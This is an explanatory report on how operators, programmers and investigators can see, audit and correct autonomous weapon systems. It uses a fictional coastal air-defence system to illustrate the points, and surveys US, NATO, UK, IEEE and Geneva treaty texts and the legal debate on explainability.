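# Transparency and Auditability of Weapon AI for Its Operators and Programmers

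## What operators and programmers would need to see

The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars define such weapons in much the same way. The definition covers landmines and missile interceptors that armed forces have had for decades, as well as the newest drones, and it does not specify whether anyone can see how the weapon works.

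Engagement limits are the bounds people set in advance on such a weapon's range, area, time, target type and number of engagements. People also specify no-engagement conditions, circumstances in which the weapon must not fire, or must stop and request human input. The operator is the trained person who activates, supervises and can stop the weapon. Transparency and auditability concern whether operators and programmers can see those limits, notice when the weapon is about to break one or already has, and correct it.

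### From detection to engagement

An attack can be divided into four steps. In detection, a radar or camera picks up an object and software begins tracking it. In identification, the software assigns the object a type, such as "uncrewed aircraft". Selection is the choice of one object as a target, and engagement is the use of force against it. Sources use these terms differently. The UN expert group on these weapons lists identifying separately in its 2026 definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, while the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "selection" for locating an object and "engagement" for judging whether it is a viable target. The four-step version is the most useful for tracing errors, because a wrong label and a wrong shot need different remedies.

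Autonomy can enter at any step. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a spectrum across functions such as sensing, identifying and engaging. A weapon might use machine learning to find and label objects but leave the choice of target to a person. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) does not count such a weapon as autonomous, although its software may be much the same as an autonomous weapon's.

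Puscas also describes three ways people can control a weapon. They can restrict the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target, and they can restrict where it operates. Through an interface, they can also monitor the weapon during use, adjust its settings, switch it off or override it. A weapon with a person "in the loop" waits for approval before it continues, while one with a person "on the loop" continues unless someone intervenes.

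Many existing weapons depend mostly on restrictions that people set before launch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of anti-radar, anti-tank and long-range anti-ship missiles, which make the final target selection within parameters that designers or operators chose earlier. If such a missile flies beyond the reach of its data link, nobody can intervene, and the outcome depends on what people saw and set beforehand.

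### A fictional system

Suppose that a coastal base runs a defensive system called Gatepost, which launches small interceptors at incoming drones and missiles. Gatepost is a fiction, numbers included. It has four engagement limits:

- a maximum range of 4 km from the launcher
- a sector, the seaward wedge between compass bearings 030° and 090°
- a time window, from 22:00 to 04:00
- two permitted target types, uncrewed aircraft and missiles.

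(A real system might also cap the number of engagements.) Gatepost has three no-engagement conditions. It must not fire at an object that transmits a friendly or civilian identification signal. It must not fire while a crewed aircraft is within 1 km of the interceptor's predicted path. If its radar and camera classify the same object differently, it must stop and ask the operator.

Gatepost's decision logic, meaning everything that leads from sensor data to a launch or a refusal, combines written rules and learned components. The range limit is a written rule. A line in the source code blocks the launch if the object is more than 4 km away, and a programmer can read, test and change that line. The part that labels objects is a learned component. Its developers trained a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, on labelled radar and camera images until its labels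 mostly matched theirs, without writing any line that describes a drone.

The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of AI-enabled systems, makes the same distinction between hand-coded logic and logic learned from patterns in training data. It adds that several training runs on identical data can produce different models, which complicates any plan to inspect the result only once.

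How much of either part a person can see also depends on the person. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice to someone who lacks the skill or time to work through it, even if the task is possible. It is opaque in principle if no human, whether developer or user, can understand it. They regard rule-based systems as generally transparent, allow that small trained models may be, and hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. One of their grounds for opacity in principle is that the necessary mathematics is not yet known, so some systems that are opaque in this sense might become understandable later. A system can also be opaque in practice because developers retrain the model every few weeks and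 a full review takes longer than that.

### Transparency, explainability, auditability

Transparency is how far a given person can see what the system is doing, why, and within what limits. Participants in international debates use the word more broadly and loosely. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, says the term can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, among other things.

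Explainability means being able to get reasons for a particular output, such as which features of an image led Gatepost's network to label it "drone". Auditability is how far a qualified person can check afterwards, from code, documents and records, what the system did and why. Functional understanding means knowing what a system will do in which conditions, without knowing how it works internally. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) draws a related distinction between predictability, where an AI system does what people expect, and understandability, where it does so for reasons people can understand.

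A weapon can have one of these properties and lack another. Gatepost's operator may know from training that the camera software confuses large gulls with small drones in heavy rain, and watch more closely on wet nights, without any idea why the network errs. That is functional understanding without explanation. Conversely, a version of Gatepost that ran on written rules alone would be easy to explain. If it kept no event record, though, its programmers could not establish what it did last Tuesday. (An event record is the time-stamped log of inputs, software version, settings, decisions and operator actions.)

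### Three users

Operators work from a display and have only seconds to act. Dstl's *How much understanding is sufficient?*, a training card from a project with Britain's defence science laboratory, recommends giving operators simple, actionable information about how the system behaves, how it fails and where its operational limits lie. Source code would not help someone with ten seconds to stop an interceptor. The operator needs to be able to foresee the weapon's next action and recognise a strange one. Under the Department of Defense test manual, testers evaluate both abilities, including when the system leaves its expected range of performance.

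A programmer or tester has weeks to examine the system and needs far more information than an operator. For written rules, that means source code and test results. For a learned component, it also means the training data, the trained model and a set of test examples that the developers have never had. Without those unseen examples, a high score may show only that the network can handle images like the ones its developers used. Summary figures are not enough. For example, image recognition in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile discussed by Wood and colleagues, is reportedly based on more than 800,000 frames. That many frames would make a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, or under four at 60, but the running time proves little by itself because, as Wood and colleagues allow, the developers probably chose still images with care. A tester who knows only the number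 of frames cannot tell whether they include fog, smoke or civilian vehicles.

Investigators work from records after the event. Dstl's card has entries for operators, supervisors, decision-makers and developers but none for investigators, whose needs are different. A record such as "Fired at 02:14" is nearly useless to them. To reconstruct a Gatepost launch, an investigator would want the label and the network's confidence in it, the object's position, the limits exactly as entered, the software version running at the time, every operator command, and what the display showed at the moment of launch. Without a record of the display, nobody can judge whether the operator had a fair chance to intervene.

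### What Gatepost's display should show

- Before an engagement: all four limits, with the range and sector drawn on a map and the time left in the window; whether the weapon will fire unless stopped or will wait for approval; each object's type, with a mark where the type is uncertain; which object Gatepost will engage next, and when; and any fault in a sensor or in the link to the launcher.
- During an engagement: the target and the interceptor, the point where they will probably meet, the distance from that point to the nearest limit, the status of the three no-engagement conditions, and a countdown to the last moment at which a stop command still works.
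- After an engagement: what the interceptor hit, or that this is unknown; whether the action stayed within every limit; whether Gatepost is ready to fire again; and confirmation that the event record is complete.

The display should also show why Gatepost is holding fire. If a drone approaches and Gatepost doesn't fire, the radar may have missed the drone, the drone may still be 5 km out, a crewed aircraft may be 700 m from the interceptor's path, or the launcher may have failed. These situations call for different responses, but they look the same on a display that gives no reasons. An operator who thought the launcher had failed, when Gatepost was actually holding for the aircraft, might try to force the shot. The message "Holding: crewed aircraft 700 m from path" would prevent that mistake. If Gatepost is holding because the radar and camera disagree, the display should show both readings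 next to the "Approve?" prompt so that the operator has a basis for deciding.

### The time budget for correction

A stop button is of use only if there is time to press it. The Department of Defense directive builds this into its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For an engagement limit the condition is

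time left before the weapon crosses the limit > time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command + time for the command to take effect.

Suppose Gatepost's operator takes 4 seconds to notice a warning and 5 to decide, the command takes 1 second to reach the interceptor, and the interceptor takes 2 more to break off. The total is 12 seconds.

In the first case, Gatepost has launched at a drone inside the sector. The drone turns, and the display warns that the interceptor will now meet it beyond the 090° line. The drone is 600 metres from that line and flying towards it at 30 metres a second, which leaves 20 seconds. The operator needs 12 seconds to correct the engagement, so there are 8 seconds to spare.

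If the target is instead a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, again 600 metres from the line, it will reach the line in two seconds. The command and the break-off alone take three seconds, so even an operator trained to notice and decide instantly would be too late.

An earlier warning would be of limited help. To leave 12 seconds, it would have to come while the missile was still 3,600 m from the line, and the system's whole range is 4,000 m. Requiring approval for every launch is no better. A missile flying straight at the base covers those 4,000 m in about 13 seconds, and noticing, deciding and sending would take 10 of those seconds before the interceptor had left the launcher. *Warfare* likewise says that two real defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, may allow for human control, but that a person is far less able than the machine to monitor and react.

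Gatepost must therefore enforce the sector limit without relying on the operator. The usual device is a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks each proposed action against the limits and blocks or overrides any that breaks them. The interceptor needs 2 seconds to break off, which is all the time available, so even a monitor that issued the stop command instantly would leave no margin. The monitor therefore has to check before launch and allow for a margin. Against a missile at this speed, Gatepost should fire only if the predicted meeting point is more than 600 m inside the line. As a result, it will let through some missiles near the edge that it could have hit within its sector.

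Other limits can be left to the operator, such as the one at 04:00, which everyone on shift can anticipate and a written rule can reinforce. The 12-second figure, however, holds only if the operator is watching and doubts the machine when there is reason to. Wood and Rebera list poor understanding of the system and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the reasons a person on the loop may be unable to intervene. Either one can increase the first two terms of the sum or keep the operator from acting at all.

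### Three causes of out-of-parameter actions

An out-of-parameter action is one that falls outside the engagement limits or that the weapon takes while a no-engagement condition holds. The relevant limits are those the responsible people meant to set, which may differ from the numbers in the machine. The term overlaps with what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But an out-of-parameter action can also hit an intended target, as it would if Gatepost destroyed a hostile drone at 04:03.

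The software may violate a limit even when the limit is set and displayed correctly. For example, the window closes at 04:00 local time, but after an update one module reads the clock in another time zone and Gatepost fires at 04:20. A programmer can find such an error by reading and testing the code, and an investigator can find it by comparing the launch time with the setting.

Someone may also have set the limit wrongly. For example, a planner might type 100° instead of 090°, and the extra ten degrees might include a helicopter route to an offshore platform. The software would then correctly enforce the wrong limit. A run-time monitor would not catch the error because it checks against the same number, and a log that records only whether each shot stayed within limits would show no violation. An operator would have the best chance of catching the mistake before activation, by seeing the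 sector drawn over a map that shows the helicopter route.

In the hardest case, Gatepost stays within every limit according to its data, but the network has mislabeled the target. Suppose it labels a light aircraft with a pilot aboard as uncrewed. Range, bearing and time are all within limits, and "uncrewed aircraft" is a permitted type. Wood and Rebera describe the same error in two settings. When an opaque recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat to a security team, someone reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and the matter ends there. An autonomous weapon has no such review. Users also cannot easily add a limit to guard against the error, because they may not know which mistakes the system is prone to make. A monitor that relies on the network's label will allow the shot. To stop it, Gatepost needs information from outside the network, such as a civilian identification signal,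 a second sensor that does not share the error, or an operator who looks at the camera picture and has the 12 seconds to act on it.

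## What directives, standards and draft international rules require

Several official texts already call for much of what Gatepost's operator and programmers would need to see, but they differ greatly in force. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the whole department, including the armed services, but it is internal policy that the department can rewrite. In Geneva, 128 states have been working on an international instrument that may or may not be binding. NATO, Britain and the engineers' association IEEE have shorter or more general texts.

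### Directive 3000.09

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing one from November 2012. It applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. A separate clause excludes mines, which would otherwise meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, as well as cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles.

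The directive requires designers to choose appropriate technologies and data sources for hardware and software, and "relevant personnel" must be able to see into, audit and explain them. The 2012 version had no such clause and listed only safety devices, protection against tampering and intrusion, and the human-machine interface as design features. The 2023 clause also requires the design to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. More dangerous weapons should therefore be easier to examine, though the directive gives no figures for how dangerous a weapon is or how easy it must be to examine.

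The audit requirement covers only "technologies and data sources", which for Gatepost would mean the source code, the trained network and the labelled images. The clause doesn't mention individual engagements, and nothing else in the directive explicitly requires a weapon to keep an event record. The nearest provisions concern data that the department collects after initial operational testing, under standards set by its director of testing. A programme could document its code and training data thoroughly, satisfy the clause, and still leave an investigator with only a log entry reading "Fired at 02:14".

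A separate clause on operators requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most of this dates from 2012, but the 2023 text added the example and changed "traceable" feedback to "transparent". This may be only a change of vocabulary, but "traceable" suggests feedback that an investigator can follow up later, and the new wording loses that sense.

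The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame. Gatepost could do either against a slow drone, but against a fast missile near the edge of its sector it can comply only by not launching.

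Because the clause refers to intentions, a mistyped sector would put Gatepost in breach. A tester could detect the mismatch only if someone had recorded the intended sector separately, which the directive does not require.

On top of these clauses come the department's AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 and the 2023 directive incorporates. Two of the five bear on transparency:

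- Traceable: relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, of how developers built it and of how units use it, with the help of transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Governable: the department should design AI capabilities with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

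The second principle does not specify whether a person or a machine must do the detecting. Either a run-time monitor that blocks a shot or an operator with a good display and a stop button would fit the wording, though Gatepost's time budget showed that the two are far from interchangeable.

Before a new weapon is fielded, the directive requires senior officials to verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. Correcting a written rule might take a one-line change. If Gatepost's network confuses light aircraft with drones, its developers need new images, another round of training and fresh tests, and the retrained network may make different mistakes. Any change after initial operational testing must also undergo further tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. The reviewers decide whether a system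 can be corrected quickly enough, with that testing included.

### Who reviews a weapon, and who can waive the review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The second review includes a check that the interface is readily understandable and its feedback is transparent.

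Gatepost would probably never go through the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations against time-critical attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Operators of this kind of weapon have the least time to notice a fault. Officials must document that an exemption applies. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules and the design rules on interfaces, time limits and auditability, but no panel of senior officials has to confirm that they do.

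For weapons that do need the review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any one of four senior officials. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the review requirements, so the clauses on transparency and interfaces formally still apply, as does the services' separate duty to carry out a legal review.

The January 2023 text still appears to be current. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) cites it as the US position in a working paper on target selection, though it could have been amended since. A law that Congress passed in December 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

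### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary ones, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts had to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text after each round.

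The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains provisionally agreed measures close to Gatepost's engagement limits. Under these measures, states should ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements it can undertake on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. States should also provide understandable interfaces, train personnel in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and take steps against automation bias.

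Under the clause on stopping a weapon, states should ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" give it a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a missile that shuts itself down after ten minutes would meet the clause even if nobody could stop it sooner. Such a mechanism limits how long an error can last, but gives operators no way to correct an error they notice.

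The draft uses "should" for nearly everything about what operators can see or do and reserves "must" for a few duties. One requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. The draft doesn't mention the records such an investigation would need. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the chapter on testing, training and bias to become binding. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, it proposed deleting the phrase that set those measures apart from states' legal obligations.

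*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), an account of the chair's online meeting with observers on 28 January, records another complaint, that the draft no longer had wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. It also records unease about the word "significantly" in the clause on mission parameters. If Gatepost widened its own sector by two degrees, one government might call the change trivial, while another might call it significant because the wider sector included a helicopter route.

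### What changed by September 2026

The missing words returned in the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 and then disappeared again. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared that draft with the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. Together with the December text, its comparison gives the following picture:

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
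|---|---|---|---|
| States able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's operation | Absent | Present | Absent |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | Present | Present | Absent |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Present | Present | Absent |
| No major change of mission parameters by the system itself | Present | Present | Accounts differ |
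| Review of later changes to targeting functions | Present | Present | Absent |
| No manufacture or acquisition of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Present | Present | Absent |
| Human role | "human judgement and control" | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |

On 2 September the Russian, Indian and Israeli delegations objected to the first row, saying that terms such as explainability and traceability had no clear meaning. A representative of the University of Nottingham proposed definitions the next day. Traceability would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions.

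The complaint about vagueness is hard to support for traceability as Nottingham defined it. An inspector could run a simulated engagement on Gatepost, give the record to a colleague who had not watched, and see whether the colleague could reconstruct what happened. Explainability is vaguer, even as defined. It is close to functional understanding, which makes the requirement easier to meet than its opponents may have feared, but someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

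Turkey argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan's delegation replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can better identify and reduce bias. The clause was removed anyway. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the session in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that the removal weakens the basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident.

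The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects had seemed less likely to be deleted because it had been in the text for a long time. Israel argued that humanitarian law requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information they have, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already limited these weapons to lawful use. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously objected to it. If the United States is right, the deletion changes no legal duty, but it removes the sentence that connected the duty to what people can anticipate before they activate the weapon.

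It is less certain whether the clause on mission parameters survived. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, but an automatic United Nations transcript shows Turkey's delegate interpreting "paragraph 36D" for the record hours before the adoption. Turkey read the paragraph as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, so some provision on the subject must have been in the text that afternoon. Either the delegates removed it in the evening, or a reworded version survived and the magazine counted the old wording as deleted.

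Judging by the same Turkish statement, the remaining text may require little. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text restates obligations a state already has. It added that the references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control, and that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. Other governments need not accept this interpretation, but Turkey would probably cite it if an outside auditor asked for a network's training images.

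The reversed order of "human judgement and control" was among the most contested points of the session. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable, while control means the power to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Once "human" comes after "control", the text no longer makes explicit that the control has to be human.

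The new definition could also complicate audits. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted report refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair maintained that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts it, because in a network of sensors and launchers one node may identify a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles may change with the circumstances. An investigator would then have to collect event records from every node that might have taken part, and the nodes' clocks would have to be synchronized.

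The report still contains a fairly direct demand for functional understanding. Presenting it the following week, in the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch described a set of measures to reduce risk that rest on people being able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the last-minute deletions but called the text a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress of the talks but is a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

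### The November conference and the great powers

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a "draft protocol" to be completed by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven states had wanted to finish in 2027.

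The conference kept the two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, under the mandate approved on 21 November, the expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Israel and Russia among the opponents of binding rules.

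Russia's position leaves little room for an international standard of transparency. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Russia could then decide what its operators see, and other governments would have no standard for judging that choice.

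China's brief statement at the same meeting welcomed the report, supported further development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. An earlier and more substantial Chinese working paper, submitted to the expert group in 2022, lists the features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including that people cannot terminate the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons are ones that people can suspend at any time, and an inspector could test for a working stop command. However, a weapon appears to need every listed feature to count as "unacceptable", so it might escape the label by lacking just one. The paper also has no detailed requirements for displays, records or explanations.

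### NATO, Britain, the Political Declaration and IEEE 7001

In October 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, "explainability and traceability", commits them to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review and validation by NATO or national authorities. The commitment is political, and the members decide how to carry it out.

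Britain's Ministry of Defence gives more procedural detail. Its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), tells staff how to apply five ethical principles from 2022. Under the principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. JSP 936 also provides for senior officers responsible for AI in each major defence organisation, so an auditor at least has someone to question. Like the American directive, it binds the issuing ministry's own people and can change without a legislative vote.

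The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, puts much of the American language into an international document. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states agree that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation of military AI should be transparent to and auditable by their "relevant defense personnel". The declaration is not legally binding, and the auditors it describes work for the same state as the programmers.

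IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest of these texts to providing a scale for transparency. It distinguishes five groups, among them users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, and defines levels for each from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, level 1 is essentially documentation of how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, the user can request a brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest action. At level 4, the user can find out what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs.

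A buyer could write "level 3 for operators" into a contract, and a tester could check whether Gatepost had the function. The standard has its own weakness when applied to weapons, because a level describes what the system offers and not what the person gets from it. An explanation that takes fifteen seconds to read would be useless to an operator who has twelve seconds to correct an engagement.

### Words without a measure

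The American, British and NATO texts use the word "appropriate", and the December draft from Geneva uses "context-appropriate". The wording is reasonable because an anti-ship missile out of radio contact cannot give people the same view or the same chance to intervene as a gun on a ship's deck, and a directive that set one standard for both weapons would be wrong for at least one of them. But two reviewers can look at the same display and disagree about whether it is appropriate without either having misread the rule.

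The term "relevant personnel" has a more practical problem, which is that it may or may not include the operator. A programme office could count only its own engineers and the government's testers as relevant, and give them excellent access to the network and its training data. The operator would then have only the interface clause to rely on.

Whether a display is "understandable" depends on the conditions of use. Gatepost's display may be clear to an instructor at a desk but much less clear to someone six hours into a night shift with three alarms sounding. The base could test this by requiring 20 trained operators to work through 30 simulated engagements each and name Gatepost's next target within 4 seconds in at least 95% of cases. Another base might accept 60% within 10 seconds, and both standards would fit the directive's wording equally well.

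The directive assigns senior officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, along with minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The missing numbers are therefore supposed to come from further guidance and from each programme's own specifications. No body yet has the job of setting such numbers for the Geneva text.

In the table below, the last column concerns the wording alone. The September entry follows the chair's description of the adopted report.

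| Text | Who | What they must be able to see or do | When | Testable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, audit clause | "Relevant personnel" | Examine and explain technologies and data sources | No time stated; the duty falls on designers | No: neither the people nor the depth of explanation is fixed |
| Directive 3000.09, interface clause | Trained operators | Tell their own tasks from the system's, follow its status, switch functions on and off | Before and during use | Partly: a tester can try the procedures, but "readily understandable" has no pass mark |
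| Directive 3000.09, time and area clause | Operators, if the weapon seeks input | Decide whether the engagement continues | When the weapon cannot stay within intended bounds | Yes, if commanders record their intentions as figures beforehand |
| Directive 3000.09, reprogramming check | Programmers | Correct unintended behaviour | Shown before fielding, needed afterwards | Partly: a tester can time the repair, but there is no deadline |
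| Geneva draft, December 2025, deactivation | Not specified | Switch the weapon off, unless it can do so itself | "In a timely manner" | Partly: the function is testable, the timing is not |
| Geneva draft, December 2025, interfaces | Not specified | Understand the interface | Not specified | No |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Not specified | Understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects | At various stages of its life cycle | No |
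| NATO principles | Not specified | Understand and review AI applications | Not specified | No: "appropriately" has no measure |
| JSP 936 | "Relevant individuals" | Understand systems and their outputs | From design onwards | Partly: an auditor can look for the design feature, but not measure "appropriately" |
| Political Declaration | "Relevant defense personnel" | Audit methods, data sources and documentation | During development | Partly: an auditor can check that documents exist |
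| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | Users | Get a brief explanation on request | Straight after an action | Yes for the function, no for whether it helps |

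## Arguments over whether operators must see inside the system

A rule requiring "appropriate" understanding does not settle whether Gatepost's operator must know why the network labelled an object a drone, or only how often it is wrong and in what conditions. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about this. Some humanitarian organisations want states to ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot foresee, even if explanations come with them. Armed forces have reasons to keep much of the information secret.

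### The legal case for explanations

Humanitarian law gives anyone who plans or decides on an attack three main duties. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include verifying the target and doing what is feasible to limit civilian harm.

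Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders cannot properly meet these duties by relying on an unexplained output. Deciding whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for instance, requires an "honest determination" from the facts available at the time. A commander who doesn't know which facts led a network to flag someone has little basis for that determination. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing civilian harm against military value, which are unlike things, and a target's military value changes as the campaign does. If software has done the weighing, the commander may not know how much the civilian harm counted. A commander also cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection.

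Some of Sullivan's main examples are systems that recommend targets to people, such as the one Israel calls the Gospel. Their users can ask for reasons before acting, which users of an autonomous weapon cannot do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), reasons that because the weapon picks its targets after activation, its users must assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, for the whole area and period. Gatepost's commander would have to do this at 22:00 for everything that might fly through the sector before 04:00. An explanation of a launch at 02:14 would come more than four hours too late for that assessment. The commander needs to know beforehand how the network handles gulls, light aircraft and haze. For autonomous weapons, the legal argument therefore supports being able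 to predict the system's behavior more directly than it supports explanations of single decisions.

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) makes a longer legal case for explanation but concedes much of this. It accepts that a commander in the field needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, since nobody can audit a network while lives are at stake. Kwik and van Engers want the explanations earlier, during development and legal review, because a network can give correct answers in tests for the wrong reasons. Reviewers can then turn the weaknesses they find into instructions, such as a ban on using the weapon in haze. Explanations matter again after an incident, because states have a duty to prevent violations from recurring and cannot easily fix a fault whose cause they don't know. Kwik and van Engers conclude only that a state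 arguably cannot use fully opaque systems in full accordance with the law.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood gives the most direct reply in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He agrees that explanations help designers and troubleshooters but expects them to do little for the people who use a weapon. He argues that no one is there to read explanations when a weapon flies unsupervised, and that a list of possible explanations written beforehand would be too long to use or would omit situations the weapon might meet. Even when someone is supervising, explanations take time and may mislead. Wood also worries that they would encourage armed forces to cut training, on the assumption that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system.

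Both sides would give explanations to programmers and testers, and neither expects an operator to study a network's reasoning during an engagement. They disagree about whether the law requires explanations at the earlier stages, and about how a commander gets the foresight that both consider necessary.

### Missiles, medicines and working dogs

People often rely responsibly on things without knowing how they work. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone established how it relieves pain. Crews fire anti-radar missiles without being able to repair or design one, and Wood considers it enough that they know when the missile will work and when it won't.

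Arthur Holland Michel objected that the operators of a drone sent to map unknown tunnels cannot know exactly what it will do. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody knows what any of them will meet. In Wood's view, people need to predict how the system will behave in a given situation.

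Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this into a proposal called "humans-as-handlers". The handler of a combat assault dog cannot see into its mind but has learned to sense when it may misbehave over months of working together. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and wants armed forces to treat the people who use opaque systems as handlers.

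Under the proposal, handlers would attend the system's training, learn what data went into it, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. They could halt a strike they judged too dangerous, and they would help with repairs after a failure. To qualify as a handler, Gatepost's operator would need to have spent weeks with the developers watching the network mislabel gulls. A two-day course before joining the night shift would not be enough.

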